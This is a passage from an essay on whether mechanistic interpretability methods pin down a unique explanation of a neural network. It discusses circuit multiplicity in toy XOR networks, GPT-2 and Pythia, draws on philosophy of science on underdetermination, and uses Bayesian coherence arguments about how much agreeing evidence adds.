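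But swaps can't distinguish Alice's explanation from Bob's. Each student's formula gives the right output for every combination of values that its two brackets can take, so both score 1. Someone could reject both by admitting only explanations in which each step belongs to a single unit, since no hidden unit computes "$A$ but not $B$" or "at least one of them". But the swaps provide no reason for that restriction.

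Méloux and two of the same colleagues later gave identifiability a formal definition that makes these choices explicit. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), an interpretability task consists of a distribution of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations and a measure of error $D$. The questions can be about ordinary runs or about interventions. The score of an explanation $e$ is its average error,

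$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

and the task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest score, apart from differences that everyone has agreed to ignore. As long as some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, and admitting further kinds of explanation can only enlarge it. For the invented network, the four ordinary inputs leave two perfect explanations and the swaps leave one.

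### What the search found

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error in one network that had learned XOR. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A second network that had learned XOR had only 59 zero-error circuits but 114,230 readings, or about 1,936 per circuit.

Starting from algorithms, they tested just two candidates and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect causal alignment. Each mapping was minimal, so none was just another with unnecessary units added. This number isn't comparable to 45,543, because the swap test is stricter than the consistency test and a search that started from more algorithms might have found more mappings.

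A network can have several circuits that reproduce its behaviour, a circuit can have several readings, several algorithms can align with one network, and one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Fixing one of these four failures doesn't fix the others. In the first network, a researcher who knew the right circuit would still have had, on average, several hundred readings of it to choose from.

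The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from 2 units to 5, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 by one count and from 8 to 3,700 by another. Weak connections are part of the reason. If ten connections are so weak that even together they never change the answer, each can be in the circuit or out of it, which makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ perfect circuits where there would otherwise be one.

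By contrast, training a network on several logical functions at once lowered the count, though not to one. This may be because a unit that contributes to several functions has to fit an explanation of all of them. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up study of small networks trained on logical functions, also found more redundant circuits when the task was simpler, and significantly more equivalent circuits in wider layers. In that study, training methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly related to uniqueness.

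Méloux and colleagues report that changing how long the networks trained or adding noise didn't remove the problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible explanations also turned up in networks with random weights, so passing the criteria is no sign that training has built anything worth explaining. The explanations of random networks may still be true, because there are only 16 logical functions of two inputs, and even a random network computes one of them once someone has chosen a cutoff for reading its output as true or false.

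Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. They searched only part of it and found 3,209 circuits. If someone could explain the rest of the network, each of these circuits could complete that explanation, giving at least 3,209 explanations of the whole network. The result shows that part of a network trained on a more realistic task can contain thousands of valid circuits. It doesn't show how many different algorithms those circuits carry out, and a network that separates two digits is much simpler than a language model.

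### Duhem, Quine and the blame for a failed test

Philosophers of science have described several forms of underdetermination, and they don't all apply to networks in the same way. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, because deriving a prediction from it always requires further assumptions. For example, the theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault's nineteenth-century experiment showed the opposite. Duhem argued that the experiment showed that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction was wrong, but didn't show which.

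When a prediction fails, it isn't always obvious which assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, supposed there was an unknown planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury and predicted a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge and concluded that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

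Someone who thinks that $h_1$ computes AND can use this move after the swap has given evidence against the explanation, by saying that the network never has $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$ in normal use, so its behaviour there is irrelevant to how it normally works. This reply has some force, because an intervention can push a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. But Larry Laudan objected to Quine that being able to keep a belief doesn't make it reasonable to keep it. His objection is strong here because the defender has to give up every prediction about what would happen if the units changed separately, and those predictions are most of what people want from a claim about what a unit does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, on Quine's side, that standards of reasonableness are themselves beliefs that people could revise.

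### Rivals with the same predictions

In another form of underdetermination, the same evidence supports more than one theory. Van Fraassen's example is Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction, so no observation could show which is true.

Most philosophers of science think theories rarely have rivals that fit the evidence equally well. They accept that any theory might have an undiscovered rival of this kind, but they won't give up a good theory for that reason. Philip Kitcher asked sceptics to produce an actual rival first. Méloux and colleagues have produced many thousands of rival explanations for small networks, which makes the problem harder to dismiss there than in physics.

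*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes underdetermination as a structural feature of inference from finite evidence. The usual comparison is with drawing a curve through points on a graph, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. XOR doesn't quite fit this comparison, because the function has only four inputs and the researchers tested all of them. Many explanations fit because the criteria leave room for choices about cuts, circuits and groupings, so running the same four inputs again would not rule any of them out.

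Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that two theories that make the same predictions now may make different ones once scientists have new instruments. The swap test is such an instrument. It separated two explanations of the invented network that agreed about every ordinary run, but it can't separate Alice's explanation from Bob's. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that equivalents like van Fraassen's only add an idle claim to a theory, such as a speed for the entire universe, and that scientists should remove the claim. Alice and Bob could likewise drop the statement that the network "first" computes the contents of their brackets, leaving the inequality for the output unit, which they both accept.

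The drawback of this remedy is that the inequality is much less like an explanation than either formula. Removing more would leave only the list of outputs, 0, 1, 1, 0. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, denies that a bare statement of a theory's observable consequences counts as a rival to the theory, because everyone already knew that one could believe only the consequences.

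### Explanations that nobody has thought of

Stanford worries about theories that scientists haven't conceived of yet. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to today's. At each stage, the available evidence also supported the later theories, which nobody had thought of yet. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have rivals that nobody has thought of either. Critics have questioned how far this record supports a prediction about current science.

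Networks that multiply permutations have also been explained in more than one way. Chughtai and colleagues gave evidence that these networks multiply matrices. The evidence also fit an account with no separate multiplication stage, but nobody proposed that account until Wu and colleagues did.

An exhaustive search covers only the kinds of explanation that the researchers decided to list. Méloux and colleagues listed explanations built from logic gates, but the invented network can also be explained without gates, as adding the inputs and checking whether the total is exactly 1. Someone who had never thought of XOR as counting could check every arrangement of gates without finding this explanation. Searches that start from an algorithm are more likely to miss explanations, since they can only find what somebody has proposed.

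### How many of the 45,543 are rivals?

The most obvious objection to the experiment is its small scale. In reply, Méloux and colleagues can point to the digit network and to the steep rise in the number of explanations as the layers grew. But training on multiple tasks had the opposite effect, and language models learn many tasks, so we can't extrapolate their number of explanations from networks with five units in a layer. There is some direct evidence from language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that separate groups of neurons in small language models could often each change the same answer, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists further signs that circuits aren't unique.

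Critics can also say the criteria were too lax. This is fair for the 45,543 readings, which only had to match values that occur in ordinary runs, but less fair for the 159 that passed every swap. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, incompatible explanations can score equally high on the swap test.

Preferring the simplest explanation would reduce the number, but may not reduce it to one. If a network contains two identical units and needs only one of them, an explanation based on the left unit is exactly as simple as one based on the right. Researchers also mean different things by "simplest". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four senses in which a circuit can be minimal and illustrates them with a toy network in which some pairs of components cancel each other out. Removing both members of such a pair changes nothing, but removing only one spoils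 the output, so a researcher who tests components one at a time will keep both.

The strongest objection to the headline number is that many of the explanations are nearly the same. If a circuit has five units and each has two acceptable readings that don't affect the others, the circuit has $2^5 = 32$ readings, but it would be misleading to call these 32 different ideas of how it works. Some explanations may also be compatible with each other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so every circuit has more than one, including the circuit itself at the most detailed level.

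Although 45,543 descriptions passed, probably far fewer of them are real rivals. Méloux and colleagues answer that the descriptions disagree about more than details, since different algorithms can align perfectly with one network. Two real rivals are enough to show that the criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. But a researcher with one explanation in hand can't infer from this how likely a seriously different one is.

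### Is one explanation necessary?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who study the insides of networks could adopt stricter criteria for explanations or combine several criteria. They leave open whether some networks have more than one valid explanation, as some scientific domains have more than one valid theory. They also suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a network, but that the lack of one is a problem for anyone who wants to understand it.

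Williams and colleagues, as pluralists, would question even that last part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position between these views. It agrees with Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people's purposes determine which questions an explanation should answer, but not which explanations answer them best. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to find. Realists have reason to agree, because even if there is a single true algorithm, they still need evidence that singles it out.

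Whether the choice between explanations matters in practice depends on what they predict. Alice's and Bob's both predict the right output whichever hidden units someone switches on or off, so an engineer could safely use either. The choice between the two readings of the invented network does matter. Given the input (1, 0), an engineer who believed that $h_1$ computes AND would raise it to 2 to turn the output off, but the output would rise from 1 to 4 and stay on.

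## Do different circuits in a language model amount to different explanations?

Méloux and colleagues could search for every circuit because their networks had only a few units. Nobody can do that for a language model, but researchers can find one circuit and then look for another that does the same job. Two papers from 2026 report such searches, and their results seem to conflict. One describes several mechanisms for a single task in the same model, while the other describes dozens of circuits that all carry out one mechanism.

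### Two circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, prompts such as "Jason and Dustin found a necklace. Dustin gave it to". The model is right if it assigns a higher probability to "Jason" than to "Dustin", so guessing would succeed about half the time. They used only prompts that the full model gets right.

GPT-2's two main kinds of component are attention heads, which carry information from one word's position in the text to another's, and MLP blocks, which are groups of neurons that process each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, which all later components take as input. A connection is the part of a component's input that comes from one earlier component, and by this count GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections.

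To run a circuit alone, Chen and colleagues kept its connections and set whatever the others carried to zero. Their search gives each connection $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$, which a function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 (drop it) and 1 (keep it). The search adjusts these numbers to make the following total as small as possible:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{size}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rest}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{overlap}}$$

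$L_{\text{task}}$ is high if the circuit gets answers wrong, $L_{\text{size}}$ if it has many connections, and $L_{\text{rest}}$ if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The constants $\lambda$ set how much each penalty counts. After finding a circuit $R$, Chen and colleagues searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections:

$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

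where $|E|$ is the number of connections in the model.

Chen and colleagues searched with a penalty for overlap and found circuit A, with 1,158 connections, and circuit B, with 1,289. Each picked the right name every time when run alone. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that shared 18.5 per cent of their connections. Chen and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake a figure like that for evidence that the search keeps finding the same thing.

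On eight other tests, most of them about grammar, the pairs of circuits shared 5 to 11 per cent of their connections and were at least 91 per cent accurate. In one of these tests, the model has to continue "Margaret is describing" with "herself" rather than "himself".

Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times on the name task, and only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits. This seems to me to be evidence that the circuits share a core, though Chen and colleagues take it as evidence that they don't. Each circuit used about 3 per cent of the model's connections, so if the searches had chosen at random, almost certainly no connection would have appeared in all 20. And with only those 11 connections running, the model picked the right name more than 90 per cent of the time.

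### A circuit of three connections

Chen and colleagues then looked among the 11 for the smallest circuit that still worked. They found one with three connections, which form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, from there to an attention head near the end of the model, and from that head to the output. Run alone, the chain was right 86.7 per cent of the time. They also removed its connections from the otherwise complete model:

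| Connections removed | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single connection is indispensable, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but the model does worse than guessing without two of them. When the researchers banned all three connections from the search, it found no circuit more than 80 per cent accurate on the full set of sentences.

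It did find accurate circuits once Chen and colleagues split the sentences into two patterns. In one pattern the repeated name comes second in the opening pair, as in "Jason and Dustin ... Dustin gave it to", and in the other it comes first. They infer that the model can do the task without the chain. But the split makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name in the sentence in one pattern and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore succeed without detecting which name is repeated, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 can do the original task without these three connections.

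### Why a model might have many circuits

Chen and colleagues argue that different circuits should often produce the same result, because there are far more possible circuits than noticeably different results. For example, a model with 40 connections would have 847,660,528 possible circuits of ten connections each. If each connection adds a fixed amount to the scores of the candidate answers, and the totals can differ in only a million noticeable ways, then about 850 circuits on average lead to each result.

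The circuits in such a group don't have to match exactly. If the right name leads by a margin $\gamma$ and no score changes by more than $\rho$, the right name still wins as long as

$$\rho < \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

because the leader can lose at most $\rho$ and its closest competitor can gain at most $\rho$. A further count shows that if a group is large enough, at least two of its circuits have few connections in common.

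The argument makes multiplicity plausible but doesn't establish how much of it to expect in GPT-2. The number of possible results multiplies with every test sentence. If the scores for one sentence can come out in 100 noticeably different ways, five sentences allow ten billion combinations, which is more than the number of circuits in the example. GPT-2 has far more circuits, but a realistic test also has many more sentences. The count also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Chen and colleagues assume that the circuits agree with the whole model as well, and that the connections' effects add up. The second assumption is doubtful for a circuit that leaves out 96 per cent of the model. The results of the searches are better evidence of multiplicity than the proof.

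### Does the intact model use both circuits?

A search over thousands of connections might put together a circuit that does the task when everything else is silent, although the intact model works in some other way. Other researchers had already found backup components in language models, which take over only after someone switches off the usual ones. Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are different because both are present and active in normal operation. Removing them is one way to find out how the model uses them:

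| How the model uses A and B | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on A alone | Fails | Works |
| Either one is enough | Works | Works |
| It needs something in each | Fails | Fails |
| **GPT-2's right answers** | **46.2%** | **45.8%** |

GPT-2 fits the third row. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model does no better than guessing. The 96 shared connections may include some that both circuits need, or B may work only when its components receive nothing from the rest of the model. In either case, B can't take over when A is removed.

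The search made this outcome likely because $L_{\text{rest}}$ penalised any circuit that the model could do without. If GPT-2 had two fully independent mechanisms for the task, removing either would leave the other working, so the penalty would have steered the search away from both. The experiment was therefore badly suited to finding such mechanisms and may have missed some in GPT-2.

The three-connection chain raises a similar doubt. Removing any one connection breaks the chain, so if the intact model depended on the chain, accuracy should fall when the first connection is removed. Accuracy falls only when a second is removed, so the three connections evidently matter to the intact model, but not just as parts of that chain.

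Circuits also overlap more when they have to pass a stricter test. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one with circuits that had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair shared 6 per cent of its connections under the loose requirement and 34 per cent under the strict one. Chen and colleagues think the strict requirement adds connections unrelated to the task. It may also exclude circuits that reach the right answer in a way the model doesn't.

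I think the objection is largely correct. Circuits A and B show that very different sets of connections can be enough to do the task under artificial conditions, but not that GPT-2 normally does the task twice.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits reflect differences in what the model does. Its researchers, one of whom also worked with Chen, used a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. The researchers made four sets of these sequences that differed in how common their words were in the models' training text, and a fifth set that mixed them. They found 75 circuits by running three searches on each set in each of five Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights.

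In the largest model, a circuit for copying rare words and one for copying common words shared only 37 per cent of their combined connections. But two circuits for words of the same frequency shared 38 per cent, so nearly all of the difference came from running the search again on fresh examples. Without that second comparison, the first would have suggested that the models copy rare and common words differently.

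The circuits also worked on one another's words. The researchers started with the connections selected for all five sets of words, then added those selected for only one set. The additions raised accuracy on the other sets by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. Connections selected for at least three sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in the four models above 70 million weights. Those selected for all five recovered only 71 per cent in the smallest model and 14 per cent in the largest. A circuit can therefore lack some of the connections that most circuits share and make up for them with others.

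The researchers also tested the intact models, without using any circuit. When they swapped in activations from another sequence at the last word, the four larger models gave that sequence's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and the word frequencies made almost no difference. This answers the worry about artificial circuits better than anything in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

A test that never finds a difference might be unable to detect one, so the researchers trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy whatever followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the earlier text and answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, switching off attention heads spoiled the copying but not the memorised answers, and switching off MLP blocks did the reverse, so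 the two rules depended on different parts of the network.

The researchers then applied their usual methods to those six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 per cent of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21 per cent. More importantly, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can detect two mechanisms that are as separate as these, but the researchers acknowledge that they may not detect subtler competition inside an ordinary language model.

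Transfer between rare and common words doesn't by itself prove that two circuits follow the same procedure, because a different procedure would transfer equally well if it didn't depend on word frequency. But the attention heads that do the copying were concentrated in the connections shared by all five sets. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended from the last word to the answer were in this shared part. This supports the usual two-step account of how language models continue a repeated sequence.

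However, the models' predictions settled on rare words about four-fifths of the way through the layers, compared with two-thirds for common words. The copying mechanism can be the same for both, even if it takes more layers to produce a rare word.

Earlier comparisons may have missed this because of how they tested circuits. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Testing the common connections this way raised their accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

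The paper gives three reasons why searches might return different circuits: the search may be unstable, several small circuits may work equally well, or the model may contain several independent pathways. The results directly support the first two. They fit the third but don't establish it, because the researchers never removed several complete circuits from a model to see what was left. A second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, gave similar results, although one of the five models did slightly better on the words used to find the circuit.

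### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz tested redundancy on a smaller scale. The company Goodfire had changed a large language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by switching off 18 neurons. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could also produce it. Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and measured the effect of every subset, which was feasible because 12 neurons have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets.

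Yavuz tested a language model on questions about capital cities with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Yavuz then replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries, and the lead hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons to be on, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried any information about Paris. The first result alone would normally count as good evidence that they helped the model to recall the capital.

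Whether a circuit "works" depends partly on what the experimenter puts in place of the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues set the unused connections to zero, while the Pythia researchers mostly replaced them with values from similar text that lacked the repetition. When the Pythia researchers tried zeros instead, accuracy in the larger models fell almost to chance.

Yavuz's second experiment used questions that need two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz asked a model only who the main character is, recorded the activations of 12 neurons, and copied them into the same model while it answered the full question. In three models from different companies, this made the answer to the first step, such as "Simba", more probable than the right answer for 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions. Copying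 the activations of 12 random neurons never had this result. Part of the effect came from disruption, since copying activations from an unrelated question also reduced the right answer's lead.

The whole group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that reversed the preference had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models, respectively. Of the questions where the full group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same on 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8, respectively.

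Simple addition can produce these disjoint subsets without separate mechanisms. If each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1 and the lead is 2.5, any three neurons will reverse it. That gives 220 smallest subsets, many pairs of which share no neurons. If the lead is 9.5 and each neuron has the same effect as before, reversing it takes ten neurons, and any two sets of ten share at least eight.

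Yavuz's measurements fit this picture fairly well. Adding up the neurons' individual effects, with some scaling down, accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the models' confidence in the right answer was lower, but for 4 of the 13 on which it was higher. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, and no model contributed more than 11 questions, so the pattern should be tested again on new data.

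### Shared parts without a shared procedure

Similar circuits might do different things. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits in five language models for six tasks, including addition, logic, the name task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10 per cent of components that a scoring method ranked as most important. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They did the same for individual neurons.

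| With one scoring method | Whole components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits were consistent from one example to the next but hardly specific to their task. For example, removing the addition circuit harmed another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit did. The neuron circuits were specific to their task but varied between examples. The name task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy.

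Overlap between circuits depended heavily on the method. Component circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task overlapped by 23 per cent on average, while those that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. If overlap were the test of sameness, a model's way of adding numbers would have more in common with its way of answering science questions than with its way of adding numbers as identified by a different method.

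In one of the models, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker for the beginning of the text. Li and Subramani suggest that such components do general work that every task needs. So the 64 per cent overlap in components between Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B is weak evidence that the two circuits use the same procedure. Each circuit also contains around 70 per cent of all the components in GPT-2, so they would almost inevitably share many.

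### When are two explanations the same?

Since neither overlap nor its absence settles the matter, a criterion has to refer to what the explanations claim. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes one. A network implements an explanation if the explanation correctly describes it at a chosen level of detail. Two explanations $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement both:

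$$A_1 \equiv A_2 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathrm{Impl}(A_1) = \mathrm{Impl}(A_2)$$

The paper also defines approximate equivalence by how far a network that implements one explanation can be from the nearest network that implements the other.

Whether two circuits give the same explanation depends on the level of detail chosen. For example, the name task could be explained as "the model picks the name that occurs once" or "the model finds the name that occurs twice and picks the other one". If explanations only have to match the input sentence and the answer, every network that does the task implements both, so they are the same explanation. If they also have to match the intermediate steps, the two explanations differ, because a network that never identifies the repeated name implements only the first. If an explanation has to list every connection and what it does, only one circuit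 can implement it, so any two circuits give different explanations.

Nobody can inspect every network that implements an explanation, so the paper offers an approximate test for two models. The test makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or those of the other model. If the two models work in the same way, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

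The researchers tried this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each program. Four programs sort the list, and two detect duplicates by counting. Networks with the same program scored high when compared. Those with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and comparisons between a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. On the name task, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, while comparisons within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

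The test has a weakness when applied to language models. The researchers made the variants by changing components outside the known circuit for the task, but Chen and colleagues' results show that which components lie outside the circuit depends on how one searches for it. The test also compares whole models, so it can't directly show whether circuits A and B inside GPT-2 work in the same way.

Chen and colleagues report which connections belong to A and B but not what steps the two circuits carry out. Both might find the repeated name and pick the other one, in which case one explanation would cover both circuits. An intervention could show whether A instead finds the repeated name while B responds directly to the name that occurs once. If so, changing the activation that represents the repeated name from "Dustin" to "Jason" should change A's answer but not B's.

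Even with that difference, "A can do the task this way when run alone" and "B can do it that way when run alone" can both be true. The explanations conflict when they are taken as claims about the intact model, such as "GPT-2 relies on A alone" and "GPT-2 relies on B alone". The removals are evidence against both of those claims.

The Pythia circuits can more plausibly be treated as versions of one explanation. The evidence from the swapped activations and the copying heads suggests that they follow a single procedure when it is described as "match the repeated words, then copy what followed". A researcher who says that a particular connection carries the match is making a more detailed claim, which another search may well contradict.

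No subset of Yavuz's neurons carries out the whole procedure, so neither description fits. The neurons are better understood as parts of a redundant whole, in which many small effects add up and not all of them are needed. If two researchers each found one of the disjoint subsets, both would be right that changing the neurons they found changes the answer. They would be wrong only if they claimed that changing other neurons could not.

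## Is a coherent story more likely to be true?

When several explanations fit the same measurements, people often choose the one whose claims best support one another. In the Rome example, "the model compares latitudes" would explain why the model answers correctly, why its written reasoning includes the word "latitude", and why its answer changes when a researcher sets unit 212 to its value for Cairo. Each of these facts makes the others less surprising. Philosophers call this mutual support coherence.

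According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most modern defenders of coherence hold only that it can justify a belief, not that it makes the belief true. On this view, coherence is a kind of evidence and can be misleading.

### One cause instead of several coincidences

The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science improves understanding by reducing the number of separate facts people have to accept. Newton's law of gravity, for example, explains falling apples, tides and the orbits of the planets. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) uses this idea of unification to argue that explanations of AI predictions should be connected stories rather than lists.

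A single explanation for several facts can be more likely to be true because the alternative is often coincidence. If each of three facts had a one in ten chance of occurring for its own unrelated reason, all three would occur together only once in a thousand cases. A single cause that would have produced all three would then explain them much better. In 1965 Gilbert Harman called this "inference to the best explanation", in which people conclude that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than its competitors would.

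Anthropic's researchers reasoned this way when they looked for one cause for both Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian answers and the mentions of a Russian speaker in descriptions of its activations. The faulty training examples they found were far better evidence than the neatness of any explanation.

How well a hypothesis explains the evidence is only part of what makes it probable. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$,

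$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and the second compares how probable the hypotheses were beforehand. A conspiracy theory can make the evidence very probable even though the theory itself was improbable to begin with. Peter Lipton, who defended inference to the best explanation, distinguished the "loveliest" explanation, which would give the most understanding if it were true, from the "likeliest". He thought an explanation's loveliness was a guide to its likeliness.

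Van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may only be the best of a bad lot. Anyone choosing between the representation and coset explanations of the permutation networks was arguably in that position before Wu and colleagues published their account.

### Two sources that agree

Coherence is most useful as evidence when separate sources report the same thing. Bovens and Hartmann (2000), in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, give a formula for this. Let $a$ be the probability of a claim before anyone reports it. Each source reports the claim with probability $p$ if it is true and $q$ if it is false, and $x = q/p$. If $n$ independent sources all report the claim, its probability becomes

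$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,x^n}$$

Suppose that two teams test claims that a particular unit represents latitude. One in ten such claims is true, and each team's test gives a positive result for 80 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones. If they test 1,000 claims, they can expect these numbers:

| | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
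| Positive in the first test | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Positive in both tests | 64 | 36 | 64% |

The claim is still probably false after one positive result but probably true after two. A third would raise the share to 88 per cent.

This only works if each test is better than guessing. If each test passed half of all claims, true or false, then 25 true claims and 225 false ones would pass both, and the share of true claims would still be 10 per cent. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* discusses a similar case, in which several witnesses come forward about a crime with ten suspects, but we have as much reason to think they are liars as not. The paper argues that such cases don't refute the view that coherence justifies beliefs, because defenders of that view can accept that agreement between sources with no credibility of their own is worthless.

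The tests also have to be independent, meaning that once we know whether a claim is true, the result of one test gives no information about the result of the other. If the second team reruns the first team's code on the same data, it will repeat every mistake, and the share stays at 31 per cent. If half of its results repeat the first team's and the other half are independent, the share is 40 per cent.

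Agreement is stronger evidence when it concerns something specific. Suppose a search for the unit responsible for an answer picks the right one out of 1,000 half the time and otherwise picks at random. After one search, the chosen unit has about a 50 per cent chance of being the right one. If a second, independent search picks the same unit, the chance rises to about 99.9 per cent, because two random picks would almost never match. But if failed searches tend to pick whichever unit is most active, they will often match, and agreement is much weaker evidence.

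### Are findings about one network independent?

Two findings about the same network can be independent, as long as they couldn't both be wrong for the same reason. A single team usually reuses its code and choice of inputs across experiments, and its members expect the same results, so one mistake can affect everything they find.

Agreement between tests also gives little support to a claim if the tests would give the same results when the claim is false. The interventions that seemed to support the coset account were tests of this kind. Their $x$ in the formula was close to 1, so even a long series of such results adds almost no support.

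Yavuz's two tests of 12 neurons show why it is useful to combine methods that can fail in different ways. The first test set the neurons to zero, and the result supported the idea that they helped the model recall capital cities. The second test swapped in activations from other questions, and the result cast doubt on that idea. If Yavuz had only repeated the first test, the results would have agreed and the idea would have seemed better supported.

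A single network provides only one case for a claim about networks in general, however many tests a team runs on it. Wu and colleagues' account fit 55 permutation networks but failed for 45 others. Someone who had examined only one of the 55 could have confirmed the account in a dozen ways without learning about the failures.

Ten agreeing findings from one team about one network shouldn't count as ten independent reports. They may count as several if the team used methods with different weaknesses, or as hardly more than one if it didn't.

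### Why no measure of coherence always works

Sources often report different claims that support one another. To measure how much this support adds, Bovens and Hartmann take the probability that all the claims are true, given the reports, and divide it by what that probability would have been if the claims had to be either all true or all false.

Bovens and Hartmann give the example of a search for a body in Tokyo, on a map of 100 equally likely squares. In the first pair of reports, one witness places the body somewhere in squares 41 to 60 and another in squares 51 to 70. In the second pair, the witnesses report squares 26 to 60 and 41 to 75. The second pair overlaps more but is vaguer, and Bovens and Hartmann conclude that neither pair is clearly more coherent. By their formula, the second pair scores slightly higher if $x = 0.25$ (0.82 against 0.81), but the first scores higher if the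 witnesses are less reliable, with $x = 0.5$ (0.87 against 0.84). But reports of squares 50 to 60 and 51 to 61 are more coherent than the first pair no matter how reliable the witnesses are.

In their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bovens and Hartmann argued that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set of claims is more probable, even when everything else is equal. The numbers below are invented, but the last two rows follow from their model. Each explanation contains three claims, and a separate source reports each claim.

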